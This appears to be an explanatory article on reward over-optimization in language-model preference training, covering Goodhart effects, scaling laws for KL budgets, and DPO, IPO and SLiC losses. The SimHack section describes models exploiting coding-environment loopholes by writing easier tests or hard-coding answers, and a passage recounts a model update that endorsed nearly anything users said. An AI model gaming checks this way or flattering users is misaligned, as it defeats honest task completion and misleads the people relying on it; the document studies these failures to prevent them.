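# When to stop preference training without a ground-truth reward, and which methods tolerate stopping late

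## Why quality rises and then falls during preference training

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model, in which developers adjust a model that already writes fluent text so that it writes text people like better. By then the model has gone through pretraining, where it learned to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, and usually supervised fine-tuning, where it learned to imitate example answers. For qualities such as tone, helpfulness or safety, there is seldom one correct answer to imitate. People also find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one, so developers collect people's choices between answers. The best-known method for training on these choices is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used for InstructGPT in 2022.

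Preference training increases a proxy reward, a number based on people's choices, which are only indirect evidence of what they want. The proxy reward stands in for the true reward, the quality people actually want, which nobody can measure during training. In many runs, the true reward rises, peaks and then falls while the proxy reward keeps rising. Training past this peak is called over-optimization.

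Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, saw quality rise and then fall when people judged it. They trained a series of models to summarize Reddit posts, optimizing some much more heavily than others against the same scoring model, and asked labelers to compare the results with summaries written by people. Light optimization improved the summaries. Heavier optimization made them worse, and at the heaviest levels the scores ran opposite to the labelers' preferences. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports the same rise and fall across a wide range of reinforcement learning environments. Its title refers to an adage from economics that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

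### From comparisons to a score

A single comparison carries little information. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from a public dataset in which someone asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions can change, and recommends checking a recent source. The person prefers the second answer, which is more up to date, longer and more cautious, but the label doesn't record which of these qualities led to the preference.

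To turn many such choices into a score, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model. Each response y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y), and the chance that people prefer one response to another depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)))

The reward model is a language model that outputs a single number, the score for a response. Training adjusts it to make the choices people made as probable as possible. When two responses have the same score, the model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding 5 to every score would leave every prediction unchanged.

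Reinforcement learning then changes the language model itself. The model in training is the policy, written π: for each prompt it gives a probability distribution over responses. It starts as a copy of a fixed reference model, π_ref, usually the supervised fine-tuned one. The standard objective is to

maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average proxy reward over the policy's responses. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model, weighted by β. Stiennon and colleagues used the penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and to keep its responses similar to those the reward model was trained on.

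Offline preference losses, such as direct preference optimization (DPO) and its relative IPO, skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on the same fixed set of comparisons. They raise the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones, with both measured against the reference model. Training involves no sampling and gives no visible score to monitor. The policy is still optimizing a proxy, because the comparisons are as limited as before, and Lambert notes in *Over Optimization*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, that these methods over-optimize too.

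Best-of-n doesn't change any weights. It samples n responses from the reference model, scores them with the reward model and returns the highest-scoring one. A larger n optimizes the reward model's score more strongly.

### Measuring how far the policy has moved

KL divergence puts such different methods on a common scale, if an imperfect one. For one prompt it is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) · log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

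where the sum runs over all possible responses. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, A and B, and the reference model gives each with probability one half. A policy that answers A 90% of the time has moved 0.9 · log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. A policy that always answers A has moved log 2, about 0.69 nats. If the reference model had given A only once in a thousand tries, always answering A would cost log 1,000, about 6.9 nats. Making a common response more common is cheap, and making a rare one routine is expensive.

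For best-of-n there is a formula that needs no measurement:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula gives about 0.64 nats for n = 4, 1.8 for n = 16, 3.2 for n = 64 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that these values are upper bounds on the divergence, which researchers had long treated as exact. The bound is nearly exact when every response is so improbable that n draws almost never contain a repeat, which is normal for long answers. It is much too high for short ones. With two equally likely responses, for example, the true divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, however large n grows.

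### What bends the curve

Optimizing hard against a reward model with errors does not always do harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives a simple example. A proxy that overstates every response by the same amount still ranks them perfectly, so no amount of selection on it can hurt.

Random noise in the reward model slows the rise in quality but doesn't cause the fall. Suppose true quality varies across responses as a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the reward model adds independent normal noise of the same size. On average, half of any high score is then quality and half is noise. Choosing the highest-scoring of n responses (best-of-n) gives an average quality of 0.73 for n = 4, 1.25 for n = 16, 1.66 for n = 64 and 2.29 for n = 1,000. The first four samples raise quality more than going from 64 to 1,000 does. The curve flattens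 until it looks like a plateau, but it never turns down. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) derived the general result that the share of a high score that reflects quality equals the variance of quality divided by the variance of quality plus noise. Quality did rise and then fall in their experiments, where a large "gold" reward model stood in for human judgment, so they concluded that something other than this kind of noise was at work.

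Letting the proxy's error depend on quality isn't enough by itself to make quality rise and then fall. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) works out the case where quality and error are both normal and correlated. As long as quality varies more than the error does, pushing up the proxy pushes up quality without limit. At high thresholds, the paper's formula makes expected quality proportional to the proxy threshold, so when both variables are normal, quality can rise or fall but can't switch from one to the other. For quality to rise and then fall, the relation between the proxy and quality has to change as the proxy rises.

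Rare, enormous errors in the reward model can make quality rise and then fall. Suppose the reward model scores responses perfectly, except that one response in a thousand, good or bad, gets a random score far above all the others. If we pick the highest-scoring of n responses, a small sample almost never contains such an error, but a large one nearly always does, and the response with the error is selected. Average quality climbs to about 2.3 near n = 130, drops to 1.2 at n = 1,000 and is back at zero, the reference model's own average, by n = 10,000. This is a simplified example of a heavy-tailed error, one whose extreme values are far more common than a normal distribution allows. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that if the error is independent of quality and its tail is heavy enough compared with that of quality, selecting for ever higher scores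 brings average quality back to where it started. A KL penalty does not reliably prevent this. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) reaches a related conclusion, that when errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than quality has, higher scores go with lower quality among the top-scoring responses.

Quality can rise and then fall when the proxy reward has a systematic bias, and length is the standard example. Let L be a response's length, measured in standard deviations from the reference model's average, and suppose L is normally distributed under that model. Let the proxy reward be L and the true quality be L − L²/4, so that extra detail helps up to a point and padding hurts after it. Optimizing the proxy reward with a KL penalty of weight β then shifts the whole distribution of L upward by exactly 1/β, and the KL divergence from the reference model, in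 nats, is half the square of that shift. The gain in average quality peaks at a shift of 2, where β = 0.5 and the KL divergence is 2 nats. At β = 0.25 the gain is zero. Below that, the policy is worse than the reference model, and its quality keeps falling as β decreases.

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) trained models on a reward that counted only length and recovered most of the improvement that RLHF had given over supervised fine-tuning. Stiennon and colleagues measured reward models' bias toward length directly by having people improve existing summaries. When the improved version was also shorter, other people preferred it 76.4% of the time, but the team's larger reward model gave it the higher score only 62.6% of the time.

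**Unfamiliar responses.** A reward model can be right about every response that resembles its training data and wrong about others. Suppose 99% of responses are familiar, with quality equal to their rank on a scale from 0 to 1. The remaining 1% are of a kind that no labeler compared, such as one rare word repeated to the end of the page. They are worthless but happen to score above everything else. Under best-of-n, average quality starts at 0.49, reaches 0.81 around n = 10, drops to 0.51 at n = 64 and ends near zero, well below the reference model. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) describes a similar proxy, built from 60,000 real responses to one prompt. It was designed to agree with the true reward except among the top-scored responses, where the relation was reversed. As n grew, true reward rose and then fell.

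Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to responses unlike the training data. Kwa and colleagues examined two small open reward models, found scores that looked mostly light-tailed, and suspected that errors and quality depend on each other. In one of their examples of a subtle dependence, the error averages zero at every level of quality, but it is large for mediocre responses and absent for very good and very bad ones. The highest scores then all go to mediocre responses with large positive errors, and quality falls back to average. On this evidence, bias and unfamiliar responses look like the usual causes in real runs, though results from two small models can't rule out heavy tails in others.

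None of this determines the shape of the curve in advance. Khalaf and colleagues list four possibilities under best-of-n: steady improvement, a rise and then a fall, a fall and then a rise, and decline from the start. Their theorem that the curve turns at most once is too strong as stated, because it puts no condition on how quality varies with the proxy score. Suppose responses are good if their proxy score is between the 74th and 97th percentiles or above the 99.7th, and bad otherwise. The chance that best-of-n returns a good response is then 23% at n = 1, 72% at n = 10, 31% at n = 100 and 95% at n = 1,000, so the curve turns twice. One peak is a reasonable working assumption when quality itself turns only once as the proxy score rises.

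### Why ordinary early stopping does not carry over

In supervised learning, the usual way to decide when to stop is to set some examples aside, measure the loss on them during training, and stop when it begins to rise. This works because the held-out loss measures the goal itself, on examples the model has not trained on.

Setting some prompts aside and scoring the policy's responses to them with the reward model doesn't show when to stop, because that score keeps rising after quality peaks. The policy has become better at earning reward on new prompts as well as old ones, so it hasn't failed to generalize. Lambert similarly distinguishes overfitting, where the training and held-out scores measure the same task on different data, from over-optimization, where the metric was never quite right.

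Holding out comparisons instead of prompts has limited value, because it tests how well a reward model, or a policy trained with an offline loss, ranks pairs of responses collected earlier. The problems arise in responses the policy has only recently started to produce. A second reward model trained on different comparisons will expose quirks specific to the first, but if the labelers prefer long answers, both models will learn that preference.

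Even real users' preferences are a kind of proxy. Lambert's *Lecture 9*, from the course that accompanies the textbook, recounts how OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on April 25, 2025 and withdrew it three days later because the model would endorse nearly anything a user said. Offline benchmarks had looked good and users in live comparisons had preferred the new version, though some expert testers had said that it felt off.

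### What it means to fail gracefully

If nobody can observe the peak in quality directly, some runs will train past it, so it matters how much quality they lose. We can measure that loss for any method by asking three questions.

Overshoot loss is the share of the peak gain over the reference model that is lost by going past the optimal setting, measured here at twice that setting. If the reference model wins 50% of comparisons, the best policy 60% and the final policy 57%, the overshoot loss is 30%. A loss above 100% means the final policy is worse than the reference model.

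Does quality have a floor? Some methods level off or fall back to the reference model at worst, and others keep getting worse.

Can the peak be predicted before the run, or seen during it?

The toy cases give very different answers to the first two, and they also show that "twice" means little until one says twice what.

| Toy case | Optimal setting | Loss at twice n, or half β | Loss at twice the KL | Where quality ends |
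|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent normal noise | none, keeps rising | none | none | no fall |
| Rare, enormous errors | n ≈ 130 (3.9 nats) | 4% | nearly 100% | reference average |
| Length bias | β = 0.5 (2 nats) | 100% | 17% | no floor |
| Unfamiliar responses | n ≈ 10 (1.4 nats) | 13% | 59% | far below reference |

Best-of-n seems to tolerate too large an n because KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, so doubling n adds at most 0.7 nats. In the length example, by contrast, halving β quadruples the KL divergence.

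Length bias is the easiest error to detect, since anyone can plot the average length of responses and see it rise. With rare, enormous reward errors, there is almost no warning before quality falls. A team that tested its system up to n = 64 would measure an average quality of 2.20, compared with 2.34 under a flawless reward model, and quality would still be rising.

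## Estimating the peak before the run

Researchers estimate the peak from experiments in which a large reward model stands in for human preferences. Because they can see its scores throughout training, they can watch quality rise and fall, fit a curve to it, and learn how the peak moves when they change a model's size or the amount of data. A team can run similar experiments on a small scale before its own run.

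### The gold-model experiment

Gao and colleagues built the setup that most later work copies. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the "gold" model, treating its scores as the truth. With it they labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They held back a tenth of the pairs for validation and trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, separately using best-of-n and proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The PPO runs had no KL penalty.

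The results are simplest in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that reward grew roughly linearly with d during training, and explains that a small change to the policy changes the average reward in proportion to its size, while KL divergence grows with the square of its size. In the previous section's length example, moving the average length by s standard deviations raised the proxy reward by s and the KL divergence by s²/2 nats.

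Gao and colleagues found that two short formulas describe the gold score:

best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

Here R is the gain over the reference model, in standard deviations of the gold score. The constants a and b differ between the two methods and between reward models. Roughly, a sets how fast quality improves at first, and b sets how strongly the proxy's errors then reduce it.

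The team chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it still predicted the gold score well when they later sampled up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The reinforcement learning formula has weaker support. The team chose it after trying several others, partly because it extrapolated better, and it can't be right at the very start of training, where its slope is infinite.

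Both formulas describe averages over many prompts, and the gold scores for a single prompt can follow a very different pattern. One test question was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. From 10 responses, the proxy picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. From 100, it picked a muddled sentence about a tornado, which scored −0.34. From 30,000, it picked an answer about potholes, which scored 0.55.

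### What overshooting costs

The peak is where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n this means a − 2b·d = 0, so the best distance is d* = a/2b and the gain there is a²/4b. (One caption in the paper mistakenly gives a/2b as the maximum score.) For reinforcement learning the condition is a − b·log d − b = 0, so d* = e^(a/b − 1) and the gain there is b·d*.

Now suppose optimization goes to x times the best distance. When we substitute d = x·d* and divide by the peak gain, a and b cancel, and the share of the gain that remains depends only on x:

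best-of-n: x(2 − x)

reinforcement learning: x(1 − log x)

At twice the best distance, the best-of-n formula predicts that none of the peak gain remains. The reinforcement learning formula predicts that 2(1 − 0.693), or about 61%, remains, so the overshoot loss is 39%.

| Distance d, relative to the best | KL, relative to the best | Gain lost, best-of-n | Gain lost, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
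| 0.5 | 0.25 | 25% | 15% |
| 1.25 | 1.56 | 6% | 3% |
| 1.41 | 2 | 17% | 8% |
| 2 | 4 | 100% | 39% |
| 3 | 9 | 400% | 130% |

Past x = 2 for best-of-n, or x = 2.7 for reinforcement learning, the formulas predict a result worse than the reference model, and it keeps getting worse without limit. Stopping at half the best distance loses much less of the gain than going to double it. The length example follows the best-of-n formula exactly, with a = √2 and b = ½, so it also lost 17% of its gain at twice the optimal KL.

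Reinforcement learning loses less from a given overshoot, but its peak is harder to locate because it depends exponentially on a/b. If a = 1 and b = 0.5, the peak is at d = 2.7, or 7.4 nats. A team that knew a but estimated b as 0.4 would put the peak at d = 4.5, or 20 nats, and would lose 18% of the gain by training that far. With the same mistake about b in the best-of-n formula, the estimated d would be only 25% too high, and the team would lose 6% of the gain.

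### From distance to steps and samples

People set the number of training steps or samples, and d follows from that. Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, KL grows roughly as the square of the number of steps, so d grows roughly in proportion to the steps. Training for twice the steps needed to reach the peak would therefore lose about 39% of the gain, and training for 25% too many would lose about 3%. These figures assume that the policy keeps moving at the same rate. Many training schedules lower the learning rate toward zero, which slows the policy late in a run, so extra steps lose less of the gain. A KL penalty also slows the policy and can stop it.

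In best-of-n, the distance d grows far more slowly than the number of samples. Suppose quality peaks at n = 16, where d is 1.35. Going to n = 32 raises d to 1.58 and loses about 3% of the gain, going to 256 loses a third, and going to about 4,200 loses all of it. Doubling n does more harm when the peak comes earlier. If quality peaks at n = 4, going to 8 loses 14%. These conversions use the upper bound that Beirami and colleagues proved, so they are inaccurate for very short responses.

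These figures don't justify comparing the two methods at the same KL, and Gao and colleagues warn against it. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n, both to reach its peak and to fall from it. Best-of-n picks among responses from the reference model, while each reinforcement learning step starts from the policy that the last step produced, and some of the resulting drift has nothing to do with reward. For example, a policy could start swapping one synonym for another, which would raise its KL without changing its quality. Even if 3 nats is the right amount for best-of-n, it can't be used to decide when to stop a PPO run.

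The two methods look much more alike when plotted against the proxy score. Reinforcement learning still began with a larger gap between proxy and gold scores, but its gold score peaked higher.

### What moves the peak

Larger reward models allow more optimization. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could fit every size of proxy with the same a, while b fell smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count. Because b is in the exponent, a modest drop in b moves the peak much later. If a larger reward model lowered b from 0.5 to 0.4 in the example above, the peak would move from 7.4 to 20 nats and the gain at the peak would rise from 1.36 to 1.79 standard deviations. For best-of-n, both constants changed smoothly with size.

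More comparisons also help once there are more than about 2,000. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than chance, and optimizing against them barely raised the gold score. Above that number, more data raised the gold score and reduced over-optimization, but a and b changed less regularly with data than with model size. Four passes over the same comparisons gave no higher gold score than one pass, while four times as many different comparisons gave a substantially higher one.

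In their experiment, a 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than the 1.2-billion one and gained less, but both peaked at nearly the same KL. If that held generally, a team could find its KL budget with less compute by using a small policy. But the experiment compared only two policy sizes, and a recent study gives another reason for caution.

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories with online DPO. Throughout training, the policy wrote new pairs of stories and learned from a language-model judge's choice of the better one in each pair. A 32-billion-parameter gold model, trained on Reddit votes, measured quality. With a 4-billion-parameter judge that wrote out its reasoning before deciding, policies with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters were still near their best when training ended at about step 460. The 4-billion-parameter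 policy peaked around step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter policy around step 130.

This result is measured in steps instead of KL, comes from a different algorithm and rests on single runs, so it doesn't contradict the earlier finding. But it does show that the peak step for a small policy can be a badly wrong estimate for a large one. The peak step also depended on the judge. The 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at step 450 when it learned from another 4-billion-parameter judge that gave only its verdict.

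Accuracy on held-out comparisons is a poor guide to the peak. In Raychev and colleagues' experiments, judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate on held-out pairs at every size, but verdict-only judges produced the better policy in seven of eight matched settings. The gold model may have favored the verdict-only judges because it was one itself. Gao and colleagues did find weak evidence that reward models with the same validation loss withstand optimization equally well, whatever their size and amount of training data. Even so, testing a reward model on a fixed set of pairs isn't enough, so a pilot has to optimize against it.

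Fresh labels should move the peak too. Many teams collect new comparisons partway through training and retrain the reward model on them. Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula implies if a team does this k times, covering an equal distance each time:

R = d(a − b·log d + b·log k)

At the distance that was best for a single reward model, two rounds would give 69% more gain than one. Taken literally, the formula also implies that k rounds multiply both the best total distance and the peak gain by k, which can't continue for long. The derivation assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, and the team did not test it. The formula does support estimating the peak again after each new round of labels.

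*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reproduced the trends for reward-model size and data size using open models from the Pythia family as policies and proxies, with a different gold model. Its experiments showed over-optimization clearly under best-of-n only when 25% of the labels were corrupted. With cleaner labels, the decline was hard to observe at a feasible number of samples. A best-of-n pilot may therefore show no peak even if one exists beyond the largest n tested.

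### How the budget should grow with data

Gao and colleagues left open how the KL budget should depend on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose an answer. With M comparisons and a budget of K nats, they prove that the attainable gain grows as

√min(log M, K)

The smaller of log M and K limits the gain, so the budget should grow with log M. A smaller budget leaves some of the information in the data unused, while a larger one adds movement that isn't based on the data.

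The proof uses a simplified setting in which every possible response has a hidden quality, drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Only a fraction p of responses are relevant to any one prompt.

One half of the bound comes from the KL budget. Shifting a normal distribution upward by s standard deviations uses s²/2 nats, as in the length example, and no other way of raising the average by the same amount uses fewer. A budget of K nats therefore allows a gain of at most σ√(2K), even with perfect knowledge of quality.

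The other half concerns how much a policy can learn from the comparisons. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. In this world the labels carry no information about responses that nobody compared, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. A policy can do no better than choose the best of the 2pM relevant responses. The highest of m normal draws lies about σ√(2 log m) above the mean, so the gain can't exceed roughly σ√(2 log(pM)), however large the KL budget.

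A policy can come close to this limit. The proof constructs one by comparing every pair among about √(2M) responses, which ranks them completely. The policy then randomly draws as many of the relevant responses as the KL budget allows and returns the highest-ranked one. For a fixed p, its gain is within a factor of √2 of the upper bound when M and K are large. The result also holds with noisy labels, but requires more comparisons.

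Under this rule, collecting ten times as many comparisons justifies only log 10, or about 2.3, extra nats, which in best-of-n means roughly ten times as many samples. If p were 1, going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons would raise the greatest possible gain by about 12%.

To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then measured the best gold score achievable with each proxy on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 responses per prompt. For the smallest proxy with clean labels, a line in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain, compared with 80% for a line in √M and 57% for a line in M.

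Log M did almost as well, at 99.0%, and slightly better when the labels were noisy. Over this range, √log M and log M are nearly linear functions of each other, so results from the smallest proxy can't distinguish them. With clean labels, √log M did better for the two larger proxies by a statistically significant margin. Under either form, the gain grows very slowly with data.

The experiments support the predicted gain much better than the budget rule, because they measure the height of the peak for each M but don't test whether the KL at the peak grows with log M. For 300,000 comparisons, log M is 12.6 nats, while 8,192 samples reach a KL of only 8.0 nats. The value of p is unknown, and so are the constants needed to convert "grows with log M" into a number of nats. The researchers also added comparisons by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons each, so the variety of prompts rose with M.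 They selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model instead of training policies, so the results leave out any drift that reinforcement learning adds.

The proof also assumes that the proxy is the best possible estimate of quality given the data, so a larger KL budget can never make the average result worse. The theory therefore locates the point where further optimization stops helping, but with a real reward model, quality may start to fall before or after that point.

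### Predicting when exploits take over

The prediction can be much more specific when a training problem has a flaw that a program can recognize. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) studied language models learning to solve programming problems by reinforcement learning in environments with deliberate loopholes. In one environment, the model could earn full reward by writing its own, easier tests. In another, it could hard-code the answers to the examples in the question. The paper aimed to predict the onset of hacking, defined as the first training step at which at least half of the model's attempts exploit the loophole.

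The share of attempts that exploited the loophole before training predicted the time of onset poorly. A model that exploited it more often at the start could take longer to reach onset. The timing also changed with the learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of attempts per problem, and it varied between repeated runs of the same recipe. SimHack therefore simulates the whole run. For each problem, it tracks the probabilities that an attempt is correct, exploits the loophole, or does neither. At each step, it draws attempts from these probabilities, then updates them using rules learned from real runs about how rewarding one behavior on one problem changes behavior on all the others. Repeating the simulation gives a range of likely onset times.

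The full dataset contains 325 training runs. In the main test, the simulator was fitted to 10 runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and predicted the median onset for eight unfamiliar recipes on a 4-billion-parameter model. Compared with 10 real runs of each recipe, the predictions were off by 11.3% on average, with a rank correlation of 0.85 across recipes. Estimating the median from five real runs of the same recipe did worse, with an error of 23.5% and a rank correlation of 0.67.

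Both methods predicted one recipe with zero error, which makes them look more accurate. The zero error is probably because that recipe's runs never reached onset, in which case the researchers recorded the final step. Without that recipe, the simulator is still more accurate, with an error of about 13% compared with about 27% for the other method.

The 10 small runs took about 133 GPU-hours, less than three runs of the larger model at about 49 each, though the simulator also needs many samples from the larger model before training. Deng and colleagues used the simulator to choose among orderings of the training problems, and the four they selected reached onset 96.6% later on average than four standard orderings.

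For preference training, this is mostly a promising idea. SimHack needs a detector that recognizes exploits and reference runs on the same pool of prompts. Coding problems have hidden tests that expose a fake solution, but no such test can establish that an answer is too flattering or too long for what it says. Onset is also a late marker, because by then half of all attempts are exploits and quality may have peaked well before.

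### Setting a first budget from pilot runs

These results are enough to set a rough budget. None of the studies tested the following steps as a sequence, and the budget is only a starting point to revise as measurements come in during the real run.

1. Choose a judge to play the part of the true reward. It can be a panel of people, or a model much stronger than the reward model and trained on different data. A judge that shares the reward model's taste for long answers will put the peak too late. Collect well over 2,000 comparisons before training even a pilot reward model.

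2. Begin with best-of-n, which needs no training. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* recommends it for such studies because it performs reliably and is easy to analyze. Draw perhaps 1,000 responses to each of 100 or more prompts, and score them with both the reward model and the judge. One pool gives the whole curve: for every n up to 1,000, average the judge's score of the winner over all possible subsets of size n, which a simple formula does without any further sampling. If the curve never turns down, raise n or accept that the peak is out of reach.

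3. Look at the highest-scoring responses in that pool. Kwa and colleagues proved that limiting KL is enough to secure good results when the reward model's errors are independent of quality and have light tails. If a few worthless responses score far above everything else, fix the reward model first, because even a small KL budget may not be safe.

4. For reinforcement learning, run several small pilots with the same algorithm and reward model as the real run, and deliberately train past the peak. Save checkpoints, and record each one's KL and its gain according to the judge. Dividing the formula by d gives R/d = a − b·log d, so plotting R/d against log d should give a straight line with slope −b. Leave out the earliest checkpoints, where the formula fails. Suppose the gain is 1.31 at d = 2 and 1.23 at d = 4. The values of R/d are 0.65 and 0.31, so b is about 0.5, a is about 1, and the peak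 is near d = 2.7, or 7.4 nats. A real fit needs many more than two points, and if they don't fall on a line, use the highest measured point instead.

5. Adjust for the differences between the pilot and the real run. A larger reward model or more comparisons should move the peak outward, but extrapolate only if pilots at two or three sizes show a steady trend. For policy size, carry over the KL and never the number of steps, and include at least one pilot on a larger policy to check that the KL at the peak stays put.

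6. Set the budget below the estimate. Suppose the true best distance is equally likely to be half or double the estimated one. Under the reinforcement learning formula, training to the estimate would keep 73% of the peak gain on average. Training to two-thirds of it would keep 82%, and that is the best choice for this degree of uncertainty. Since KL is the square of distance, two-thirds of the distance is about 44% of the KL. In the example, an estimated peak of 7.4 nats becomes a first budget of 3.2.

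7. Convert the budget into steps using the real run's own early measurements. If there is no KL penalty, the learning rate is steady and d reaches 0.6 after 100 steps, the policy should reach 3.2 nats, where d is 1.8, at around step 300.

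## Choosing a loss for offline preference data

Even a careful estimate of the peak can be off by a factor of two, so it helps to choose a training method whose results get only slightly worse when training goes past the peak. For teams that train directly on a fixed set of comparisons, this mostly means choosing the loss, the quantity that training reduces.

### What the coefficient β controls

DPO starts from the same objective as reinforcement learning, the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. For any reward r, the policy that maximizes this objective is

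π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The policy multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, and Z(x) rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x)

Researchers call the first term the implicit reward. The second term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry model compares two of them. What remains is the margin m, which measures how far training has raised the preferred response relative to the rejected one:

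m = log(π(preferred) / π_ref(preferred)) − log(π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected))

The predicted probability that people choose the preferred response is 1/(1 + e^(−βm)). DPO maximizes the probability of the observed choices, so its loss for one pair is the negative log of that probability, log(1 + e^(−βm)).

In reinforcement learning, β penalizes drift from the reference model, but in DPO with a finite dataset it doesn't limit how far the model can drift. Suppose 100 people compare the same two responses and 73 prefer the first. The loss is then lowest when the reward gap βm is 1, where m is the margin, because a gap of 1 predicts a 73% chance that the first response is preferred. But datasets usually have only one label per pair, so the loss is lowest when the model predicts that label with 100% probability. No finite margin reaches that, so the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. A larger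 β makes the loss flatten out at a smaller margin, which slows the drift but doesn't stop it.

IPO, or identity preference optimization, uses the squared loss (βm − 1)², which is lowest at a margin of exactly 1/β. *Suan* (2026) describes this as a way to keep the margin from growing without bound. A third loss, SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration), uses max(0, 1 − βm), which reaches zero at the same margin and stays there. For one pair with β = 0.1, the losses are:

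| Margin m, in nats | DPO | IPO | SLiC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start of training) | 0.693 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.313 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.127 | 1 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.007 | 16 | 0 |

At a margin of 20 nats, DPO is still pushing the two responses apart, SLiC has stopped, and IPO is pulling them back together.

IPO's target limits the margin but doesn't directly limit the KL divergence. A margin of 10 nats can mean that the preferred response's log-probability rose by 5 and the rejected one's fell by 5. It can also mean that the preferred response's fell by 20 and the rejected one's by 30, with the lost probability going to responses that nobody compared. With any of these losses, a team has to measure the KL that a given β produces.

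### What happens past the peak

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested all three losses on summarizing Reddit posts in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 pairs, using seven values of β for each loss and size. Each run lasted one epoch, or one pass over the data. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with human-written ones.

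With all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Runs with small values of β, which allow wide KL budgets, did best after about 25% of the epoch and then got worse while the KL kept rising. At the batch size used, that is about 180 steps, only 30 steps after the learning rate finished warming up. Each run had only a few checkpoints, so the true peak may have come somewhat earlier or later, but a single epoch can still be too much training.

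DPO and SLiC behaved similarly. IPO declined less, with little or no decline at 6.9 billion parameters. Some of this advantage may come from staying closer to the reference model, since IPO also ended at a lower KL for the same β.

With the same β, the smallest model drifted much further than the larger ones, reached lower win rates and began to decline almost immediately. Raychev and colleagues found that larger policies peaked after fewer steps, but those policies learned from a separate judge. With an offline loss, the policy is also its own reward model, so a larger policy has a larger reward model, and larger reward models tolerate more optimization.

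The team also fitted Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula to the win rates, and its error was half that of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in the distance d, the form Gao and colleagues found for best-of-n, fitted about as well as the formula. The formula and this quadratic predict very different losses from overshooting, so the steepness of the decline remains uncertain.

DPO tends to make responses longer, but when a length penalty was added to the 2.8-billion-parameter runs, the win rate still rose and then fell, and the decline may have been worse. At low KL, the penalized model did worse than the ordinary one. Length also explained more of the implicit reward in smaller models and in runs with tighter KL budgets, which suggests that policies rely on simple patterns when their capacity or KL budget is limited.

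The usual training measurements did not reveal the peak either. For DPO and SLiC, the win rate had little relation to the loss or to the share of pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly. IPO showed a weak relation, but only because larger models scored better on both, and it disappeared among models of the same size. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) reports that stopping DPO at the lowest loss on held-out comparisons also picked an inferior checkpoint.

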